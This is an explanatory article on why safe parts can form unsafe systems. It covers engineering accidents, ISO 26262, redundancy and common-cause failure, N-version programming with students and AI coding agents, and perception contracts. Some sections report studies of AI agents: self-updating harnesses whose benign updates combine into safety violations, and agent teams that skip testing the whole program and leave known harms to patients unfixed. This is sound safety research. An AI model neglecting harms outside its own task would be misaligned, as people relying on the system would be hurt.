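A part that has worked well for years can become dangerous when its surroundings change. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, flight 501, in June 1996, about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its guidance unit came from Ariane 4 and ran software that converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The designers had left this conversion unprotected because the number stayed small on Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster, so the number overflowed. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down.

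According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and two fatal crashes followed.

In both cases, the part had a real record of success, but that record was evidence about how it worked in its old surroundings. In contract terms, the new system relied on the part's guarantee without satisfying the assumption behind it.

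### A proof with three capabilities

Accident reports show that parts that appear safe individually sometimes form an unsafe system. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that checking the parts one at a time, however carefully, cannot rule this out.

In this model, an agent is a set of capabilities, and rules determine which capabilities yield others. The closure of a set, written cl, is every capability the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

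The proof is a counterexample with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only one of the capabilities u₁ and u₂ is safe, but an agent with both can reach an unsafe capability, f. For example, an agent that can read confidential customer records (u₁) and send email outside the company (u₂) could leak the records (f).

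The rule has to require two things at once, because if every rule had a single precondition, the pair could reach only what one agent or the other could reach alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have long studied how combined permissions can give someone more access than intended. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, state the same conclusion for agents that write and run programs, which can be provably safe alone but behave unsafely in a group.

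Spera examined 900 records of tasks that needed several software tools and found that 42.6% had at least one step that needed two or more earlier results together. The rate was 47.4% in one dataset and 36.5% in the other. The joint requirements that the counterexample depends on are therefore common, but these rates don't measure how often anything forbidden results. Joint requirements can be harmless, as in Spera's example of a travel agent that can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa clearance. The same team also processed both datasets, using an automatic rule to infer the dependencies in one of them, and results from two further datasets were still pending.

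### Updates that are safe alone and in pairs

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe results in AI agents that revise their own harness as they gain experience. The harness is the memory, prompts, skills and tools surrounding the agent's language model. Suppose a standing rule lets a group of authorised users use any account in the agent's memory. One update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another update adds a bank account to the memory. Neither update does harm alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

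The experiment, published in September 2026, used ordinary updates rather than ones designed by an attacker. For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three versions behaved safely and each update left the agent useful. They then counted how often the version with both updates broke a safety rule, and checked the record of the run to confirm that the combination was responsible. For triples, they ran all eight versions and required the seven with fewer than three updates to be acceptable.

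| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

The rates for pairs range from 1.5% to 18%, so they depend heavily on how the tasks were chosen, and the study used only one model, Qwen3-32B. But testing pairs would not have caught the 18 unsafe triples, since every pair within them had passed.

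Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, prompts and skills, and tools each have n possible states, there are 3n² + n³ combinations across two or three of them. That is 1,300 when n is 10 and more than a million when n is 100. An unsafe combination can also go unnoticed in the harness until a later task uses all of its members. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a monitor that recorded which states might interact and checked only the combinations a task was about to use. The monitor reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%.

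### Teams of agents that each do their own job

In the experiments on teams, the parts are whole agents, and dividing the work among them itself causes problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 per patient.

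In the team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules, and eight programmer agents each wrote one. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A small gap on one task therefore did not predict a small gap on the other.

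Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the assembled program on real data. When they found that it missed patients, they were also less likely to fix the problem, often because it lay outside their module. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, based on another model's reading of the transcripts, and it was weaker in the news task.

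Having the agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to write down the system's safety requirements and also appoint a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the assembled program and could change any module. The written requirements alone modestly improved results in the sepsis task, but they didn't make agents test the whole program more often.

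The agents in these teams shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and had the agents compete for scarce resources, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. Most of its measures concern the group's performance rather than safety violations, though the clinic task comes close to measuring safety. In that task, an urgent patient needs an appointment before a deadline, and somebody has to rebook the patient who gives up a slot. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, a single agent handling every caller succeeded 84.6% of the time with Claude Opus 5, compared with 70.2% for a team with one agent per caller. With GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 92.6% and 56.9%.

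Missing information explained only part of the failure. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end. Many of the agents offered a later appointment instead of displacing a routine one, which is reasonable for one caller but not what the clinic needed.

### What contracts can and cannot answer

All these results show that a system is not necessarily safe just because each part is safe in isolation. Contract-based reasoning does not rely on that inference, because it also requires engineers to check that each part's assumptions are met.

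Spera's counterexample is easy to handle in this way. The specifications are that one agent has only u₁ and the other only u₂, and the domain assumption is that the two together yield f. Anyone who tries to derive "nobody reaches f" from these statements will notice that it doesn't follow. The first agent's contract could assume that nothing it works with has u₂, and composing the two contracts would show that the second agent violates this assumption. Spera's theorem rules out checking the agents separately, but Spera gives a similar remedy that checks the combination. It computes the closure of the combined set of capabilities, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list.

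In hindsight, the accidents look similar because each design depended on a condition that did not hold. The reactor's instruction to hold everything steady depended on a steady plant, Ariane's conversion on a limited horizontal velocity, and Uber's one-second delay on an attentive operator. The phrase "no component failed" needs care, however, because whether a failure belongs to a component or to an interaction depends on how the analyst divides the system (Ladkin, 1999). In the Uber car, the classifier and the path predictor interacted badly if they are treated as separate parts, but if they are treated as a single perception system, that system failed to predict a pedestrian's path.

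Some of the experiments also suggest that stating agents' obligations to each other can work. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents not to put off urgent patients by offering alternatives, to act on facts learned from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

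Proponents of system safety reply, with good reason, that the missing assumption is easy to write down after the accident. Contracts describe only the quantities that somebody thought to include, so the calculation omits unforeseen pathways. Rushby's model checker found assumptions that a designer might miss, but only about signals already in the model. Partitioning makes such a model more trustworthy by restricting how components can affect each other. But it cannot show that the intended interactions are safe, and it doesn't address hazards such as the plant heating up or the operator getting bored.

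Even when engineers find an interaction between parts, their fix can make the system less safe. Uber and Volvo foresaw that their radars would interfere with each other, so they switched off the car's factory automatic emergency braking. This stopped the interference, and a review confined to the radars would have approved it, but it also removed a protection against the operator's inattention.

Rushby explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes and engines, not the components inside them, because it has to consider how components behave together in a particular aircraft. He judged in 2011 that guaranteeing critical properties from components alone was generally infeasible, though worth pursuing as research.

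Regulators treat an aeroplane's engine as a component under something close to a contract. US rules require the engine maker to supply installation instructions that state what its safety analysis assumes about equipment and procedures outside the maker's control, such as warning devices and maintenance checks. The aeroplane's maker must follow those instructions to install the engine, and regulators still examine the whole aircraft.

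## Architectural requirements for separation and redundancy

Engineers can prevent some interactions between a system's parts by separating them, but this supports the safety objective only if the remaining interactions are safe. They can also add redundant parts so that a single failure does no harm. Such redundancy supports the objective only if the redundant parts rarely fail together.

### Partitioning in aircraft computers

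Rushby writes that in older aircraft, each function had its own computers. A faulty autopilot could send bad data to the flight management system, but it couldn't stop that system from calculating or communicating. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on shared computers and networks, so a fault in one function could spread to others. Partitioning protects the functions from each other as if each still had its own equipment.

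The main resources to partition are processors and networks. On a shared processor, a faulty program could write into another program's memory, use up the processing time or corrupt the processor's state. A separation kernel, a small layer of software beneath the programs, prevents this by controlling what each program can access. On a shared network, a faulty component could transmit constantly and block everyone else's messages. To prevent this, additional components between each part and the network limit when or how often that part can transmit. These additional components can also fail, for example when radiation upsets a circuit, so partitioned networks are hard to design.

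Engineers also write a configuration, many megabytes long in a modern aircraft, that specifies which programs run in each partition and which partitions may communicate. Partitioning prevents interactions through any other pathway. It also lets engineers add a new program without undermining what they have already established about the existing ones.

Partitioning alone is enough for some security properties. If the requirement is that no information passes from a secret partition to an unclassified one, a configuration with no path between them meets it, whatever the programs do. But many secure systems let information out after a program called a sanitiser has removed the sensitive parts. In those systems, partitioning can guarantee that nothing bypasses the sanitiser, but somebody still has to show that the sanitiser removes what it should.

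Most safety properties depend on what the programs calculate. In the emergency brake, partitioning could ensure that only the decision program can send a brake command, but a brake that never activated could still meet every partitioning requirement. The safety objective also requires the command to come at the right moment, which depends on the camera, the calculation and the road.

### Freedom from interference in cars

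ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing. Below level A, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

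A car maker may want to run a QM map display on the same computer as a level D braking program. By default, all the software on that computer must meet level D. The maker can avoid the expense of bringing the map display up to level D by demonstrating freedom from interference, which means that no failure can cascade from one element to another and violate a safety requirement.

The standard covers interference between programs through memory, timing and the exchange of information. The map display could overwrite the stored distance to a pedestrian, occupy the processor until the braking program misses its deadline, or flood the network with messages. Typical protections are hardware that blocks access to other programs' memory, timers that detect a late program, and counters and checksums that reveal lost or corrupted messages.

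Freedom from interference doesn't rule out common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one cause. For example, a drop in supply voltage could stop two programs even if neither interferes with the other. Freedom from interference is enough between a map display and a braking program, since the braking program doesn't rely on the display, but it isn't enough between two programs that are supposed to back each other up.

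### Splitting an integrity level between two elements

Developing software to level D is expensive, but ISO 26262 lets engineers reduce the burden by dividing a level D requirement between two redundant elements, provided that each can satisfy the original requirement by itself. The permitted combinations are C with A, B with B, and D with QM. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, each combination adds up to 4.

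Suppose the requirement not to brake hard on an empty road has level D. The designers could have two programs check for an obstacle and let the car brake only if both report one. Either program alone can then prevent such braking, so each might need only level B.

This requires the two elements to be sufficiently independent. Independence is stronger than freedom from interference because it excludes common-cause failures as well as cascading ones. Engineers have to look for anything the two elements share, such as a power supply, a clock, a software library or a mistaken specification. Two copies of one program would not usually qualify, because they contain the same bugs. The standard's original targets for random hardware failures still apply, and engineers still have to integrate the two elements to level D.

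Adding levels together is a convention. A program's level describes how rigorously it was developed and doesn't give a failure rate, so nobody can calculate from the levels alone how often two level B programs will fail together.

Redundancy against one hazard can also make another worse. In the example, the car brakes only if both programs detect the pedestrian. If each program misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about two of every 10,000 encounters.

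### How shared causes limit redundancy

Suppose either of two channels is enough to keep the system safe, and each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ when the system needs it. If they fail independently, both fail with probability p² = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 1%, the shared causes contribute 10⁻⁶ and the independent failures about 10⁻⁸. The total is roughly 100 times what it would be if the channels failed independently.

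| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adding a third channel adds almost no protection if even 0.1% of failures have a cause that disables every channel. On Ariane 5, a third guidance unit running the same software would have shut down like the other two.

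### Three sensing subsystems and a vote

Redundancy is especially attractive for self-driving cars because testing a whole car for very rare failures takes so long. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) sets a target of at most 10⁻⁹ at-fault accidents per hour. An American driver spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, so one person would need more than three million years to drive 10⁹ hours.

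The proposed solution is to build three sensing subsystems, each with a different technology, and to treat a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger. This protects against misses, where a subsystem overlooks a danger, and ghosts, where it reports a danger that isn't there.

They don't assume full independence. For any two subsystems, with A and B standing for "this subsystem misses a danger", they assume that

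P(A and B) ≤ c × P(A) × P(B)

A majority vote among three subsystems misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, each pair misses together with probability at most cp², where c = 1 for independent subsystems and a larger c allows them to fail together more often. There are three pairs, so the vote misses with probability at most 3cp².

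With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the results are:

| c | Chance that a second subsystem also misses | Upper bound for the vote, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The bound meets the target at c = 1 but is 30 times the target at c = 100. Ghosts double the bound to 6cp², so c can be at most about 1.7 if the bound is to meet the target.

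Designers can compensate for a large c, but only if they know its value. Because p is squared, making each subsystem ten times as reliable offsets c = 100, and this takes about ten times as much testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 10⁵ examples per subsystem would be enough, instead of 10⁹ for the whole system, so even ten times as many per subsystem would be far fewer than 10⁹.

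Subsystems can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if no subsystem affects another. Suppose two subsystems miss dangers only in heavy fog, which occurs in 1% of driving hours, and each misses once per 1,000 hours of fog. Averaged over all driving, p is 10⁻⁵. Even if their misses in fog are independent, they coincide in one foggy hour in a million, or 10⁻⁸ of all hours. That is 100 times p², so c = 100.

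In general, write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two subsystems' failure probabilities in given conditions, and E for the average over all conditions. If the failures are independent within each condition, then

c = E[θ₁θ₂] / (E[θ₁] × E[θ₂])

Eckhardt and Lee analysed the case in which θ₁ and θ₂ are equal. In that case, any variation in difficulty makes c greater than 1. Littlewood and Miller extended the analysis to deliberately different designs. If the conditions that are hard for one subsystem are easy for the other, c can fall below 1.

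Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on such differences between sensors. Radar works well in bad weather, but metal objects can cause errors that are rare with cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, while lidar tends to report ghosts (objects that aren't there) because of particles in the air. Their analysis counts misses and ghosts separately. They add that ghosts are less dangerous in fog because a cautious subsystem will already have slowed the car.

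These arguments are plausible for the weather, but sensors have other problems in common. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify faults as hardware, environmental, calibration, software or combined faults. Research they review describes how temperature shifts the calibration of both lidar and radar, and how water and dust on a radar's surface degrade it. They find that earlier work paid little attention to simultaneous faults. Even three good sensors can't correct a mistake in software they all feed, such as the path predictor in the Tempe crash.

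### How c could be measured

Measuring c in the obvious way would take longer than testing the complete car, which the argument was meant to avoid. Testers would drive with all the subsystems running and count how often two fail together. To show with 95% confidence that an event occurs less than r times per hour, they need about 3/r hours without seeing it. Testing the complete car against the 10⁻⁹ target would therefore take about 3 billion hours. Meeting the target for both misses and ghosts requires each pair's rate of joint failure to be below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, whatever the values of c and p, and showing this would take about 18 billion hours.

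Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that redundant versions fail independently at the low failure rates life-critical software requires, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it as an axiom.

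Testers could instead estimate c from the formula above by measuring each subsystem's failure rate separately in fog, low sun, heavy rain and so on. This needs less driving because failures are more frequent in difficult conditions. But it assumes that the list of conditions is complete and that the subsystems fail independently within each one. A shared software bug that weather doesn't trigger would not appear in the estimate.

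Another option is to inject faults. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines that simulate faults in recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Such tests can show whether two subsystems fail together when a fault occurs, but not how often that fault occurs on the road.

The remaining option is to study systems that fail often enough to count, and then judge how far the results carry over.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

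In N-version programming, several teams independently write programs from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs as they run. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals near Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if they disagreed. Neither arrangement helps when both programs make the same mistake, and the self-checking pair has the same weakness.

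Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

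Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 yes/no results was wrong, even if its final decision to launch was right.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests if failures were independent. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together in two of those tests.

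Many pairs never failed together, but some were much worse than the total suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If they had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. For this pair c is about 1,070, the maximum possible given the Irvine program's failure rate.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some came from a shared misunderstanding of geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

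The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted programs as failing together when their wrong answers differed, although comparing the answers could detect such a failure. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it doesn't work. Proponents of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of the criticism misdescribed their work.

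Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the same specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs often failed together even when they were written in different languages. Of the 146 such pairs where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

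Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a few very poor programs, including one that failed more than 10,000 times. About 68% of the possible trios never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures, because at least two of their members usually shared a mistake.

### Correlated errors between learned components

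Separately trained neural networks also tend to make errors on the same inputs. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculated that splitting a car's perception into two independent subsystems could reduce the test data needed by a factor of about 28,700. They then trained networks to classify small images, varying the networks' training data, design and starting values. Even the most diverse networks' errors had a correlation of nearly 0.6. If that correlation persisted at p = 10⁻⁵, a second network would fail in about 60% of the cases where the first did, and c would be about 60,000.

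Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not nearly enough for the testing argument. These experiments used toy problems with high error rates, and nobody knows how the correlation changes as failures become rare.

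In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) studied a more relevant task, detecting objects in driving-simulator images. One detector made errors on 19% of objects. When five different detectors were given the same image, all five made errors on 4.4% of objects. Five independent detectors with a 19% error rate would all do so on about 0.03%. Running one detector on five cameras mounted up to 60 cm either side of the centre reduced errors less, to 9.7%.

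How often two detectors failed together depended on which ones were paired. Nagao and Machida's figures imply that when one of two versions of the YOLO detector made an error, the other also did about 77% of the time. For FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, the figure was about 36%. The corresponding values of c, about 4.1 and 1.8, are low but not reassuring, because c can't exceed about 5 when error rates are near 20%. At p = 10⁻⁵, the same 36% overlap would make c about 36,000.

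Recent studies of language models suggest that buying components from different companies isn't enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, so improving the components may not reduce the overlap. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

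When models share errors, voting can be worse than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written code in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as expected if their errors were independent. The paper recommends measuring the correlation again after each model update, since an update can change which errors the models share.

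Knight and Leveson explain that hardware designers look for failure modes that redundant parts share, and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. Designers can still miss some, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For the emergency brake, an architectural requirement could specify separate power supplies and sensors that work on different physical principles. It could also set separate limits for daylight, rain and low sun on how often a second detector may miss pedestrians that the first one missed. A test team could check such a limit with a few thousand recorded misses, but most of these would be common kinds of miss, and the safety objective also depends on the rare ones.

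## Requirements on the learned component

Limiting how often two detectors fail together doesn't specify what each one must do. Engineers can specify the correct output for every input to conventional software, but they can't do this for a pedestrian detector because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Even the people who label training examples don't apply a fixed definition. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels were only 81% consistent with their first.

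Engineers can instead work backwards from the safety objective and ask which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. They can state the answer as a perception contract, which gives the acceptable outputs for each situation, or as a number, such as a minimum accuracy.

### Perception contracts

The simplified brake triggers when the measured distance falls to 37 m, and it must send its command while the obstacle is still at least 35 m away. Its sensing contract required accuracy to within 2 m at every distance, which is more than the brake needs. A reading of 60 m for an obstacle 80 m away does no harm, because the car shouldn't brake yet and doesn't. But a reading of 40 m for an obstacle 35 m away delays the command until the car can no longer stop in time. A requirement fitted to the brake could therefore allow any reading above 37 m at a true distance of 80 m, and any reading up to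 37 m at a true distance of 35 m.

A perception contract is a map M that does this for every state. If x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed, M(x) is the set of outputs that the perception component may give in that state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance.** The real component's output always lies in M(x), for every state x and every environment (such as the light and the weather) that the contract covers.
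- **Correctness.** The system stays safe if M replaces the real component, so that in each state perception may return any output in M(x), including the worst one.

Together, the two conditions imply that the real system is safe. The proof is by induction over steps, like the one for components that rely on each other. If the correctness proof covers the current state, conformance ensures that the next output is in M(x), so the correctness proof also covers the next state.

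Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier and correctness harder, so a contract that allowed every output would be trivial to meet but useless. The weakest assumption of Păsăreanu and colleagues depends only on what the rest of the system can tolerate, whereas a perception contract must also fit the network's behavior. If the network's errors are larger than the system can tolerate under some operating conditions, no contract exists for those conditions. Engineers then have to improve the network, make the rest of the system more tolerant, or exclude those conditions.

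### Finding the conditions in which an aircraft can land

Li and colleagues used an algorithm to find both a contract and the conditions in which it holds. Their main example is an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway in each image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft has to stay within a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. They could analyse the aircraft's motion mathematically but not its perception, so they ran the actual perception code on simulated images with different ambient light levels and sun angles.

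The algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample states and environments, run the perception software on them, and record its outputs.
2. Fit M(x) to the outputs as a ball. One regression sets its centre, and another sets a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs, here at least 91%.
3. Calculate every state the aircraft could reach if perception could return anything in M(x).
4. If all those states are safe, stop, because M is a contract. If at some moment all of them are unsafe, stop and report a counterexample. Otherwise, divide the starting positions into smaller sets, narrow the range of environments around normal conditions, and start again.

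After 12 rounds of narrowing, the algorithm found a contract that excluded most very dim and very bright light. It also excluded a region of nearly normal ambient light with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees to the runway, where glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the key points. At the same sun angles but about half the normal ambient light, the landing was still safe because the sun made up for the dimness. Simply requiring normal brightness would have included the dangerous region and excluded the safe one.

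The aircraft stayed in its boxes in all 30 simulated landings under the remaining conditions, but left them in eight of 10 landings under the discarded conditions. When Li and colleagues allowed a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated landings from it were unsafe. In their second example, a racing drone flew safely in all 20 flights inside the conditions found, but in only one of 20 outside them.

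The safety proof doesn't quite cover these landings, however. It requires every output to lie in M(x), but only 92.4% of the sampled outputs did. In the 30 test landings the share was 98.6%, so on average about 14 of the roughly 1,000 outputs in each landing fell outside M(x). (For the drone, Li and colleagues aimed for only 70%.) The landings were probably safe because a few bad estimates hardly move an aircraft before good ones follow. That explanation requires the bad estimates to be scattered, but the conformance figure would be the same if they all came in a row. One landing did leave the set of states that the algorithm had calculated as reachable. Thirty successes are also too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% with 95% confidence.

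### From single images to whole runs

A safety argument needs a bound on error that holds throughout a run. Conformal prediction is one statistical method for getting such a bound. Testers record the errors from N examples, sort them by size, and choose one near the top as the bound. If the next example comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a risk the testers choose.

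*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) explains why applying conformal prediction to each frame separately gives needlessly loose bounds. If a run has T frames, each frame's bound has to hold with probability 1 − α/T for the whole run to reach 1 − α. For 95% confidence over 1,000 frames, each bound has to hold with probability 99.995%, which makes the bounds too loose to prove much.

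Geng and colleagues instead treat a whole run as one example. They also let the bound vary with the state, since camera images blur at high speed and laser sensors do badly at certain angles. For a simulated car climbing a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the safety proof had to cover far fewer states with these bounds than with bounds that varied with time.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises the earliest work on perception contracts for lacking coverage bounds of this kind. These bounds are an improvement, but the method needs at least about 1/α recorded runs to give a finite bound at risk α. That is about 100 runs for a risk of 1% and about 100 million for a risk of 10⁻⁸. At the rates in a typical safety objective, collecting this data is no easier than testing the whole system.

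The bounds also hold only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge for their own contracts. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, found no work on perception contracts that had examined what happens when the distribution changes. They propose a two-part guarantee. Engineers first prove that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β if a statistical model of its perception is right. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the model is right there too. If the new environment looks different, γ rises, so engineers can see that the guarantee is weaker instead of unknowingly relying on a false one. This requires collecting data, including the true states, in each new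 environment.

### Correcting perception in operation

A car on the road can't check a perception contract, because M starts from the true state and the car has only its own estimate. It can, however, use the map in reverse. For an output y, the set M⁻¹(y) contains every state in which the contract would allow y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to supply a similar set for a small drone that had to land on a pad. On test data, the set contained the pad's true position more than 99.8% of the time. The drone landed safely when its controller used the set, but not when the controller used only the original estimate.

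*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) applied the idea to simulated cruise control, in which a car keeps to its lane and follows another car. The system works out which states could have produced the current perception output, then steers and brakes as if the riskiest of them were the true one. The tests covered all 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in every combination with perfect perception, but with real perception software it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased the car's travel time by an average of 2.8%.

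Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to conformance, meaning that the true state was not in the set. They had built the set with another neural network, trained on about 5,000 examples, and on test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction therefore shifts what must be proved from one learned component to another, though the second has an easier task because it only has to estimate how large the first one's error might be.

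The results also varied with the steering controller. With one controller, the correction made all 15 unsafe combinations safe. It did so for 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third. A requirement on perception therefore depends on the controller, and a team that replaces the controller has to derive the requirement again.

Preparing for the riskiest possible state is safe only if the action chosen for it is also safe in the less risky states. Miao and colleagues state this as an assumption, which is reasonable when caution can at worst slow the journey. The assumption fails for an emergency brake whose safety objective also covers ghost braking. If the possible states include both "pedestrian ahead" and "empty road", preparing for the riskiest one means braking hard, which is a hazard if the road is empty.

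### From a failure rate to an accuracy

Developers of neural networks usually work to scores such as accuracy, so many safety engineers want a requirement in that form. The University of York's AMLAS guidance covers how to build a safety case for a learned component, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins found that it doesn't explain in detail how to write such requirements or trace them to the system's objective. With other York researchers, they then worked through an example in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), which starts from a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and arrives at scores for a neural network.

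The system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers. The main requirements are:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car leaves the safe driving area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The position error exceeds 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
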